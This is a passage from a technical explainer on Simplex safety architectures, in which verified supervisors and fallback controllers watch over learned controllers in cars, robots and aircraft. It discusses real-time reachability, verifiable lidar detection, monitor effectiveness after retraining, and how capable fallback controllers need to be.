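6. If time remains, halve the time step and start again, which usually gives smaller boxes.

The braking car shows why shorter steps help. Suppose it accelerates from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² for one second. With a single step, the program uses the full speed range of 20 to 22 m/s for the whole second, so it calculates a distance between 20 and 22 metres. With two half-second steps, the range narrows to between 20.5 and 21.5 metres. The true distance is 21 metres. Because the boxes are always too large, they can cause false alarms but not missed detections, as long as the model is right.

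On an inverted pendulum with four state variables, checking safety during operation enlarged the region in which the AI could keep control by 227%, close to the maximum of 247% estimated by simulation. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) reports that the method also ran on small embedded processors.

If the supervisor runs out of time during a refinement, it can safely use the last finished result. If it hasn't finished the first pass, it has no proof and must switch to the safety controller. This is safe if the previous check covered the time until the switch takes effect.

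The supervisor still has to detect in time that it has no answer. Lübke and Schupp note in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* (2021) that many safety-critical systems need a guaranteed upper limit on computing time, while the earlier algorithms guaranteed only that their answers would improve the longer they ran. Their version sets its precision according to the time available. On a small microcontroller, the lowest limit they could guarantee was about 33 milliseconds, which is too slow for a machine that needs a decision every 10 milliseconds.

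### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need to verify the safety controller at all. In their design it produces a plan, meaning a list of commands, and the supervisor always keeps one plan that has already passed its check. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The safety controller builds a plan that starts with this command and continues with its own commands for bringing the machine to safety.
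3. The supervisor runs the whole plan through a model of the machine. The plan passes if every state along the way is safe and the machine would stay safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the supervisor keeps the old plan.
5. The supervisor sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and removes it from the list. When only one command is left, the supervisor keeps repeating it.

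If a new plan passes the check, the machine carries out its first command, which comes from the AI, so the AI is in control. If the plan fails, the machine carries out the next command of the older plan. The AI regains control as soon as a new plan passes.

Suppose the car's safety controller is a neural network that can steer onto the hard shoulder as well as brake, and the stored plan is to brake in lane. The AI now proposes to accelerate, and the network proposes to swerve onto the shoulder afterwards. If the simulation shows the car hitting a barrier, the supervisor rejects the new plan and the car brakes in lane, so it stays safe even though both controllers were wrong.

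Mehmood and colleagues call a plan permanently safe if following it, and then repeating its last command, never leads to an unsafe state under any disturbance in the model. They prove two theorems:

- **Safety.** If the first stored plan is permanently safe and the supervisor accepts only permanently safe plans, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. The proof is an induction like the one for the classical design. After one step of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the supervisor only ever replaces it with another such plan.
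- **Transparency.** The AI's command reaches the actuators at every step if three conditions hold. Each command must leave the machine in a state from which a permanently safe plan exists, the safety controller must always find such a plan, and the supervisor must accept every permanently safe plan it receives.

The second theorem matters because a supervisor that rejected every new plan would satisfy the first. But the second theorem's conditions are hard to meet. A real safety controller will sometimes fail to find a plan that exists, and it then takes over from the AI unnecessarily.

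### Robots and F-16s under Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations in which one supervisor checked a joint plan for a group of machines. In the first test, robots started at rest on a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side. Both controllers used model-predictive control, which the researchers deliberately made unreliable by cutting the optimisation short.

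With seven robots, the safety controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The supervisor rejected it, and the stored plan brought all the robots out safely. With 12 robots, the supervisor used stored commands 10 times. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just over the minimum of 1.7.

The supervisor's test required the robots to keep their distance throughout the plan and to finish it heading along lines that didn't cross. The second requirement isn't strict enough. If a fast robot follows a slower one on a parallel course half a unit to the side, their lines never cross, but the faster robot will pass well inside the 1.7-unit limit. Nothing like this happened in the reported runs, in which the backup plans sent the robots outwards from the circle. But the safety theorem requires a supervisor that accepts only permanently safe plans,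 which this test doesn't guarantee.

The second test used a detailed F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft. An autopilot sent every aircraft straight across a circle, towards a collision in the middle. The safety controller was a set of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that engineers have mostly analysed for encounters between two aircraft. Mehmood and colleagues compared following the networks' turn instructions directly with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, where the required separation was 1,500 feet:

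| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone caused much larger detours. With 15, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

The checks would have to be faster in a real aircraft. The simulator ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the supervisor made a decision every two seconds. One processor simulating 15 aircraft one after another could therefore simulate only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, while a 90-degree turn at the networks' strongest setting takes 30 seconds. Faster code or more processors could probably make the checks fast enough.

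The F-16 supervisor also used the same model that flew the aircraft, so the test didn't measure the effect of model errors. For the seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues did calculate the effect of sensor errors and disturbances, and the calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. With sensor errors, the range of possible positions widened over time because a fixed list of commands can't correct for drift. Long plans are therefore harder to approve than the reactions of a safety controller that keeps measuring its position.

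### Model cars on a race track

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues use real-time reachability on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their supervisor computes the boxes the car could occupy over the next second if the AI's current command stayed fixed. If a box still touches a wall or a traffic cone after refinement, the safety controller takes over. The AI gets control back after 25 safe checks in a row, which takes 1.25 seconds.

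This is a weaker check than the one Bak and colleagues used, because it doesn't test whether the safety controller could recover. Musau and colleagues chose one second based on the time the car needed to stop from speeds below 1.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, the full-size braking car would pass the same check with a wall 30 metres ahead, although it needs 40 metres to stop. The safety controller, which steers towards the widest gap, was also unverified, and Musau and colleagues say that the architecture as a whole has no guarantee.

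The tests used four learned controllers, all trained in simulation without obstacles. In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute, the car collided 93 times. Looking further ahead eliminated these collisions in later runs.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs on a track without cones. However, the learned controllers drove only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the controller and settings. Most of the real track was less than a metre wide, compared with at least two metres in simulation, so the predicted boxes kept touching the walls. Because the safety controller did most of the driving, the lack of collisions is mainly evidence that it drove well.

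The calculation itself was fast enough. The car made 20 decisions a second. Each check was allowed 25 milliseconds and took about 10 on average. The program estimated that each refinement would take at least twice as long as the one before, and it stopped if too little time was left. It still missed the deadline in some checks, fewer than 2% on average, because it ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run.

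Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, added other moving cars, which the supervisor assumed would keep their speed and direction. They tested three controllers in simulation at three speeds, with and without Simplex. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of runs with a collision:

| Main controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
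|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network using a camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The gap-following controller did worse with Simplex. It collided ten times, all in the less crowded races at the lowest speed, 0.5 m/s, where it had no collisions without Simplex. This may be because the safety controller drove at no more than 0.3 m/s and stopped near obstacles, while the other cars kept moving at 0.5 m/s. An unverified safety controller can create new dangers, and a supervisor that checks only the main controller's commands won't prevent them.

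The same study measured how uncertainty in the car's model reduced the camera network's time in control. When the supervisor treated the car's parameters as exact, the network was in control 80% of the time. Allowing for parameter errors of 25% reduced this to 56%, and allowing for errors of 45% reduced it to 38%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the network was in control less than 2% of the time with the 45% error allowance.

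### Extending the recoverable set during operation

Maderbacher and colleagues save the results of safety calculations to avoid repeating them every time the machine reaches the same place. They begin with a small set of states, computed in advance, from which the safety controller can recover. When the AI's command would take the machine outside this set, a program tries to prove that the safety controller could also recover from the new state and those around it. If it succeeds, the supervisor adds these states to the set and won't have to intervene there again.

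If the proof fails, the program can try to repair the safety controller with a patch, a short series of commands that leads back into the known recoverable set. It proves that the patch is safe before installing it. In a small example, a value must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial recoverable set runs from −1 to 2. A new proof extends the set to 4. At 6, the safety controller would let the value rise past the limit, so the program adds the patch "down, down", which brings the value back to 4. A further repair extends the set to 8. The program can also take a patch from the commands the AI would issue next, if it can prove them safe.

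Maderbacher and colleagues tried this with a simulated car on versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone racing circuits. The initial set took about 20 minutes to compute, each new proof took less than a second, and an ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds. Most of the new proofs came in the first lap, and the number then settled at around 40 per lap.

Proving a larger area at once saves work but fails more often. In 7.5 laps with the smallest area tested, the program extended the set 2,945 times and the safety controller intervened 123 times. With an area four times as wide in each direction, there were 803 extensions and 268 interventions.

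Even a proof that takes under a second may be too slow for one control cycle. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest letting the safety controller take over in the meantime and using the finished proof on later occasions. Repairs take even longer. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours on the Spielberg track and 18 hours on Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend making the repairs in a simulator before the car drives. Their model also lets the car change speed instantly, so it omits the main difficulty of the braking car.

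While driving, the 2026 robot of Jäger and colleagues only has to combine the sets of recoverable states already proved for different path curvatures. The supervisor accepts only states from which the robot can recover on every curvature it may meet before the recovery ends. On gentle stretches, this leaves the AI more room than a single set that also has to cover the sharpest bends.

The guarantee now depends on estimating the curvature correctly. If the supervisor averages over many points of the path, it can miss a sharp bend and use the wrong set. If it uses only a few points, noise causes false alarms. Jäger and colleagues chose the longer average for the real robot, which reduces false alarms at some risk to safety.

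The robot also has two versions of the safety controller. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually gets back to the path sooner. The AI keeps control as long as at least one version could recover. During a recovery, the supervisor can switch from the slower version to the faster one once that is safe.

Having both versions available gave a modest benefit in simulation. The AI kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower version and 0.39 metres with only the faster one. With a ten-step look-ahead, the real robot exceeded its limit only when both versions were available. This happened three times, by up to 11 centimetres, when the supervisor switched directly to the faster version. The extra freedom had probably used up a margin that was covering errors in the model.

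### Is the exchange worth it?

Mehmood, Bak and colleagues argue in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* that their design replaces a difficult safety proof with the easier problem of making the supervisor's check fast enough. This is largely right for Black-Box Simplex, because a slow check reduces performance but not safety. But the supervisor becomes more complicated, and it is the only component that still has to be correct. Engineers must verify a program that simulates the machine and recognises plans that keep it safe permanently, which is much harder than verifying a comparison with a fixed limit.

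Checking safety during operation requires a trusted model, just as a proof in advance does. It only allows the model to be more detailed, or to be updated as conditions change. The system can still be unsafe if the model is wrong. For example, a stored plan to brake in lane may fail if another driver does something the model excludes.

The system also needs a safe initial plan before the AI gets control. This was easy in the experiments because the robots could stay where they were and the F-16s could circle forever. A parked car can likewise stay parked. But before a driver can hand over to the AI on a motorway, the supervisor must find and approve a complete plan for stopping from that speed in that traffic.

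The approach of Jäger and colleagues looks better for a single machine with few state variables, because the supervisor needs little computing time and engineers can inspect the proofs before the machine moves. For 15 aircraft with 240 state variables in total, computing a useful recoverable set in advance is unrealistic, so checking one plan at a time is more practical.

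## Can the supervisor see well enough to judge the AI?

The switching rule for the braking car uses the gap to the obstacle, and the safety proof assumes that gap is known. On a real road, the supervisor has to work it out from sensor data. It can do so with a guarantee for solid, stationary obstacles above a certain height, provided the air is clear and the car keeps to a speed limit. The guarantee does not cover a red light, a cyclist who is about to turn or anything hidden by fog.

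### Measured states and inferred states

In the classical setting, instruments measure the state, such as a pendulum's angle, with a known maximum error, and engineers can add that error to the safety margin.

No margin can compensate for an obstacle that the perception software misses completely. If the software does not report a broken-down lorry, the supervisor calculates the gap to whatever lies beyond the lorry and leaves the AI in control because that gap is large enough.

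*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) surveyed four fatal crashes involving automated driving with published investigation reports. In three of them, the system had not detected a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

The simplest source of information for the supervisor is the AI's own perception, but a supervisor that relies on it can catch only bad decisions about things the AI has detected. If the AI misses a lorry, it will propose to drive on and will also report a clear road, so the supervisor will approve the command.

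The AI's confidence in its answers doesn't solve this. In a set of safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe two ways to measure that confidence. One is to train the network to give a confidence value with each answer, but engineers must then test to find a safe threshold and recalibrate it whenever the network changes. The other is to run the network on many slightly altered copies of the input and count how often the answer stays the same, but an unfamiliar object can produce the same wrong answer every time.

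Alternatively, the supervisor can have its own perception, but that perception must be verifiable. Otherwise the safety argument depends on a second neural network instead of the first. Bloomfield and colleagues keep learned components out of the monitor's checks because such components could make the monitor's behaviour unverifiable. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), from an earlier project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warned that some vision algorithms may be intrinsically unverifiable for the properties that matter to a vehicle's safety.

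Combining several unverified detectors helps only if they fail on different things. The 2021 templates include a calculation in which five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, and a majority vote finds 99.1%. If all five miss the same 5% of objects, perhaps because their training data contained nothing similar, the vote can't find more than 95%.

### A lidar detector with a proof

Bansal and colleagues made perception verifiable by narrowing its task. To avoid a collision, the car needs only the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that it must not cross, so it does not have to identify the obstacle. Overestimating the distance is dangerous and needs a strict limit, whereas underestimating it only makes the car brake early.

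An ordinary geometric algorithm can do this with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The lidar has a stack of lasers tilted at different angles. In each horizontal direction, the algorithm, called Depth Clustering, assumes that the lowest beam has hit the ground and works upwards:

1. It calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the next one up. On a flat road this is zero.
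2. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one step to the next, it marks the upper point as part of an obstacle.
3. It then marks every higher point in that direction as well.

The proof is short when at least two beams hit an obstacle's vertical surface. Let α be the slope from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle. The slope from there to the second point on the obstacle is 90 degrees, so the slope changes first by α and then by 90 − α degrees. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, and the algorithm must mark the obstacle.

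Because the beams spread out, an obstacle has to be taller to catch two of them at a greater distance. The exact minimum height rises unevenly from beam to beam, so Bansal and colleagues drew a straight line above it. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

y ≥ kx + c,

where *k* and *c* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Further proofs cover sloping surfaces, obstacles raised off the ground, changes in the road's gradient and measurement noise.

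The guarantee has several conditions:

- The beams must come back. Fog, smoke, dust and rain can prevent this, and so can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough not to fit between neighbouring beams. With the lidar on the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo, that means about 18 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. On the Waymo cars this rules out anything closer than 6.7 metres, where other sensors mounted lower down would have to take over.
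- The obstacle's surface must be steeper than the 10-degree threshold.

Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these to detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to labels that were too large or out of place. In the other 10, the detector had split one vehicle into two pieces.

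This supports the proof but would be weak evidence by itself. The researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 cases show the same vehicle in successive frames. Even if every case were independent, finding no misses would only rule out a miss rate above about 1 in 2,500.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, which reduces false alarms, but an error in those steps could still discard a real obstacle.

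*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the rule to an air taxi that must detect obstacles while landing. It uses a simpler, more conservative limit on the size of obstacle the lidar is certain to detect.

### From detection range to a speed limit

A car that can be sure of seeing an obstacle only within *x* metres must be able to stop within *x* metres. With a reaction time *t* and a braking rate *b*, its highest safe speed is

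v = √((bt)² + 2bx) − bt.

This is the earlier stopping-distance formula solved for speed. It leaves out the AI's acceleration because the supervisor also keeps the car below the limit.

Take k = 0.01 and c = 0.1 metres as illustrative values, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 m/s². An obstacle half a metre high satisfies the rule up to (0.5 − 0.1)/0.01 = 40 metres away. The limit depends heavily on the smallest obstacle the car has to avoid:

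| Height of obstacle | Certain detection within | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 10 m | 8.6 m/s (31 km/h) |
| 0.3 m | 20 m | 12.7 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 0.5 m | 40 m | 18.6 m/s (67 km/h) |
| 1.0 m | 90 m | 28.5 m/s (103 km/h) |

Someone therefore has to decide which objects a car is allowed to fail to detect. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) leaves this decision to safety regulations.

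Bad weather lowers the limit further. The paper's rule-of-thumb estimate is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A lidar with a range of 100 metres would reach 10 metres in haze, which allows a speed of 8.6 m/s with the same brakes. In dense fog it would reach one metre. The simulated lidar's lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 metres away, so in such fog the lidar would detect no ground points and the guarantee would fail at any speed.

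In Perception Simplex, the supervisor uses the detector to find obstacles and compares them with the AI's list. If the AI has missed one that the car could hit, the supervisor applies the brakes.

This check is narrower than the classical one because it tests only whether the AI has detected an obstacle, while the classical check tests whether the AI's command avoids it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road. The supervisor brakes until the AI detects the deer, then releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. They reason that hitting the deer may be better than hitting other traffic, and that the supervisor can't determine which is worse. But the same rule would let an AI drive into a wall it had detected.

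The system was tested in 2,400 simulated runs in which a car using Baidu's Apollo driving software approached another vehicle from different distances and at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high and braking at 7.5 m/s², the formula gave a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s. This corresponds to guaranteed detection only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar could measure up to 100.

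In a third of the runs, the researchers removed the obstacle from the AI's detections. At speeds below the limit, the results were the same as when the car braked from the first moment, but at speeds above it there were more collisions. Only three of the tested speeds, 5, 10 and 15 m/s, were below the limit, so the runs are a rough test of its accuracy.

The calculation also assumed a worst-case computing delay of 0.01 seconds, but the measured worst cases for the two parts of the safety software add up to 0.048 seconds. Correcting this lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 m/s. The wait for the next lidar scan can matter more. At two scans a second, it can last half a second, which would lower the illustrative limit for a half-metre obstacle from 18.6 to 16.4 m/s.

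The theorem applies to obstacles that stand still or move away. At 18.6 m/s, the car in the example needs four seconds to stop. A large dog running towards it at 10 m/s would cover the 40 metres in that time.

### Using the AI's lane detection

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a harmless obstacle beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues presented in May 2026, reduces this problem by having the AI and the supervisor exchange information. They call this supervisor, which has its own perception and brakes, the safety layer.

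The safety layer can send back the constraints that an unsafe proposal violated, such as the position of an obstacle the AI missed, so the AI can try once more before the safety layer brakes. The second proposal has to pass the same check, which preserves safety, but the proof does not account for the time the AI takes to produce it. At 18.6 m/s, the vehicle travels nearly two metres during each extra tenth of a second.

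In the other direction, the safety layer uses some of the AI's outputs, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues sort these outputs by their relationship to the AI's obstacle detector, whose mistakes the safety layer has to catch:

- **Independent outputs** neither feed the obstacle detector nor depend on it. The safety layer may use them, and lane detection is the example.
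- **Upstream outputs** feed the obstacle detector, as a program that cleans up the sensor data would. The safety layer may not use them. If that program erased an obstacle, the AI would miss it, and a safety layer working from the same cleaned data could miss it too.
- **Downstream outputs**, such as a planned route, depend on the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues exclude these as well, because using them would create a feedback loop that their analysis does not cover.

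The safety layer uses the lane boundaries to choose its response to a missed obstacle. It brakes if the obstacle is in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator if it is in the next lane, and ignores it if it is farther away. Bansal and colleagues prove that a missed obstacle cannot cause an unsafe action if lane detection is correct.

### What the tests showed

They tested the lane link in the CARLA simulator, in daylight and without traffic. To imitate an AI that misses an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each setting had ten runs:

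| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Collisions, obstacle in the next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information raised the completion rate beside an obstacle from 0.1 to 0.7. Even with so few runs, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The completed routes took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the AI alone, which drove faster than the safe limit.

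The absence of collisions is weaker evidence. The AI didn't collide even without protection when the obstacle was in the next lane. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, both safety systems braked, and no car completed the route. The lane link could cause a collision if the safety layer misidentified an obstacle as being in the next lane, and none of the runs tested this.

The network in CARLA could not accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested that link separately, with a different driving program in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 routes on which it had to get past a missed obstacle in its own lane. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the safety layer's braking point. The two links have therefore never run together in one vehicle, even in simulation.

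### How independent is lane detection?

Bansal and colleagues assume that lane detection is correct, and compare this to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic. This is true of large errors, but a boundary that is wrong by half a metre may only make the car drive slightly off-centre. If the AI also misses an obstacle at the edge of the lane, Perception Simplex will still brake, while Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator.

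Suppose lane detection and the AI's obstacle detector both fail. Suppose also that the lane error has a 20% chance of causing an accident by itself, the missed obstacle has a 90% chance if nothing stops the car, and the lane error has a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. By Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the chance of an accident is then 92% for the AI alone, 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. The added risk is marginal, as they describe it, only if lane errors rarely mislead the safety layer.

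How much this matters depends on how often the obstacle and lane detectors fail together. In the paper, "independent" means only that neither detector uses the other's output. In the CARLA tests, a single end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road surface could affect both. If each detector fails in one situation in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one in a million. If a lane failure accompanies a tenth of the obstacle failures, both fail in one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

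Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume that failures are independent, and to estimate their correlation from experiments where possible. Replaying commands from an empty road cannot measure this correlation, because it imitates a missed obstacle without disturbing lane detection. A more direct test would be to degrade the network's camera images and count how often both outputs go wrong.

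The assumption that obstacles are stationary also matters more once the safety layer uses lanes. Bansal and colleagues argue that motorway driving is still possible under this assumption, because oncoming traffic is separate and vehicles ahead are moving away. But a vehicle in the next lane can cut in, and by then the safety layer may only have released the accelerator.

### Training the AI can make the supervisor less useful

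One could estimate a vehicle's accident rate by multiplying how often the AI creates a dangerous situation by the share of those situations the supervisor fails to handle. Measuring these two numbers separately takes much less driving than waiting for the complete vehicle to have accidents. After retraining the AI, a manufacturer could update just the first number, but only if the supervisor remained equally effective.

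Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, a study from the University of Florence and City, University of London, showed that this can go wrong. They saved five successive versions of a driving network during training and drove each one through 2,400 scenarios in CARLA. They then replayed the runs with a conventional lidar monitor that could apply the brakes in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training:

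| Traffic | Crashes per km, AI alone | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The extra training made the AI alone safer at every traffic level but made the car with the monitor less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the AI alone crashed 26% less often, but the car with the monitor crashed 18% more often. Anyone who assumed the monitor was still as effective as before would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

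The monitor had not changed. Suppose an early version of an AI gets into 100 dangerous situations. In 80 of them, a stationary obstacle is straight ahead, which the monitor always handles. In the other 20, a vehicle comes from the side, which the monitor always misses. The monitor prevents 80% of the crashes, and 20 remain. Training then reduces the first group to 20 but increases the second to 25, because the AI now drives more boldly. The AI gets into only 45 dangerous situations, but the car crashes in 25 of them, and the monitor prevents only 44% of the crashes.

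Common dangers are often easy for both the AI and the monitor, and the AI has the most examples of them to learn from. The AI's remaining faults may be in situations that are hard for both. Bloomfield and colleagues describe another kind of fault that a monitor can miss, in which a small change in the input makes a network's output jump. The monitor does not react if every output stays within the permitted limits.

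Retraining the AI on the supervisor's interventions, as Phan and colleagues did with their rover, could strengthen the effect, because the AI would learn from the mistakes the supervisor catches but not from those the supervisor misses. Terrosi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, but their figures give little evidence of how common it is on real roads. The network was immature, crashing every few kilometres even at its best, and all its versions came from one training run. The set-up also ruled out accidents caused by the monitor, for example by braking suddenly in front of another car. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first at every traffic level.

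The lidar detector's proof still holds after the AI is retrained, but it covers only obstacles that meet its conditions. After retraining, a larger share of the remaining accidents may involve cases the proof doesn't cover, such as low objects, moving vehicles or fog. A manufacturer that retrains the AI therefore needs to test the complete vehicle again to know its accident rate.

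## Must the safety controller be as capable as the AI?

So far, safety controllers have mostly had to brake, or steer a small robot back to its path. That is enough when the machine can safely stop where it is. Where stopping is dangerous, the safety controller has to keep operating the machine, but usually only until it reaches a safe place, which takes far less ability than the AI's whole job. A safety controller as capable as the AI would also defeat the purpose of Simplex, because nobody could verify it either.

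### The case for two equally capable systems

The argument that the safety controller must match the AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some machines have no safe stop within reach when something goes wrong.
2. The safety controller of such a machine must continue the task.
3. Continuing the task in an open environment, among other road users and unexpected obstacles, takes perception and planning close to the AI's.
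4. The manufacturer must therefore build two systems of comparable ability.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) states that a car may have no safe place to stop within reach. Stopping after a critical error could be very risky in a tunnel or the left lane of a motorway, so the car must keep at least a reduced ability to drive.

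If the manufacturer built the car's main system twice, the duplicate would be as hard to assure as the original, and both could fail for the same reason. If the two systems had different designs, they would sometimes disagree, and the car would need a way to decide which one was right.

Törngren and colleagues propose a simpler second channel that can carry out several safety manoeuvres, such as an emergency stop or a drive to the side of the road, within a limited time. They want it to be deterministic and to use explicit models so that engineers can analyse it. The channel would keep driving the vehicle without continuing the whole task.

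### The case for unequal functions

Zheng and colleagues reject the conclusion, writing that the architecture does not require the two controllers "to provide equivalent functionality". The safety controller only needs a simple, verified way to maintain or recover safety, such as emergency braking, hovering, aborting a manoeuvre or continuing at restricted speed.

Zheng and colleagues' examples depend on a safe condition that a simple controller can reach. An airliner's oxygen masks work on the same principle, since they only have to keep everyone conscious until the pilots descend to breathable air, a few minutes away. This can fail in one of the cases they discuss, a drone that can hover only until its battery runs down and then has to land. They describe NeuroSymLand, a system in which a neural network interprets the ground below before the drone decides on a landing, and they say that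 a small verified controller could hardly reproduce the abilities of such systems. If the drone is above a crowd, its safety controller may need much of the same perception to find a safe place to land.

Zheng and colleagues also limit their claim to a "defined operating envelope", the conditions under which engineers have proved the safety controller safe. Törngren and colleagues object that classical Simplex makes a "closed world assumption", because engineers must work out this envelope before the machine operates. On a public road, a car's ability to recover also depends on what other drivers do.

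### How far away is a safe stop?

The two sides disagree mainly because they have different machines in mind. Sorting some examples by the nearest safe stop shows where each is right:

| Machine | Nearest safe stop | What the safety controller must do |
|---|---|---|
| Parked robot arm | Where it is | Hold still |
| Car on an empty road | A few seconds ahead | Brake |
| Car in a tunnel | Beyond the exit, perhaps a minute or two away | Follow the lane, keep its distance, then stop |
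| Aircraft in cruise | A runway, perhaps hours away | Keep flying, avoid terrain and traffic, then land |

The argument that the safety controller must be as capable as the AI doesn't apply to the robot arm or to the car on the empty road, because both can stop safely. Braking from 20 m/s takes the car four seconds and requires no knowledge of traffic rules.

The car in the tunnel has no safe place to stop until it reaches the exit. If the exit is 1.5 kilometres ahead, the safety controller has to drive for 100 seconds at 15 m/s. It must find its lane and react to moving vehicles, which is more than the verified lidar detector in the previous section can do. But it doesn't have to turn across oncoming traffic or work out whether a cyclist at a junction is about to pull out.

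An aircraft in cruise can't stop, so its control system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing the task after a failure. This still doesn't require a second AI, because continuing the task doesn't take perception close to the AI's. Ordinary autopilots hold a course and an altitude without learned perception, since the sky around a cruising aircraft is mostly empty and air traffic controllers keep other traffic away. Landing at an equipped runway is harder, but engineers automated it long before they used neural networks for control.

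All three premises are true at once only when a machine must keep moving for a long time in crowded, unpredictable surroundings. A car in dense traffic on a long elevated road with no hard shoulder nearly meets these conditions.

### How good must a temporary driver be?

A safety controller that has to drive can be a much worse driver than the AI because it drives so rarely. If the supervisor hands it control once every 1,000 hours, for 100 seconds each time, the safety controller drives for 1/36,000 of the time. Even if it had accidents at 1,000 times the AI's hourly rate, it would add less than 3% to the total number of accidents.

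This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because the safety controller tends to take over at difficult moments. A safety controller that is 1,000 times worse on an average stretch of road may be even worse just after the AI has made a mistake.

Extra ability in the safety controller also gives the AI more freedom. At 20 m/s, a car that can only brake needs 40 metres to avoid an obstacle, ignoring delays. A car that can also move two metres sideways, with a sideways acceleration of up to 4 m/s², needs about 28 metres:

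1. It accelerates sideways for half the manoeuvre and slows its sideways motion for the other half, so in *t* seconds it moves 4t²/4 = t² metres.
2. Moving two metres therefore takes √2, or about 1.4 seconds.
3. At 20 m/s, the car travels about 28 metres in that time.

Such a safety controller would let the supervisor leave the AI in control for another 12 metres. But it would have to confirm that the space beside the obstacle was free and would stay free, which is much harder to verify than a distance straight ahead. The manufacturer can therefore choose how capable to make the safety controller, but a more capable one needs more verification.

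### Symmetric and asymmetric designs

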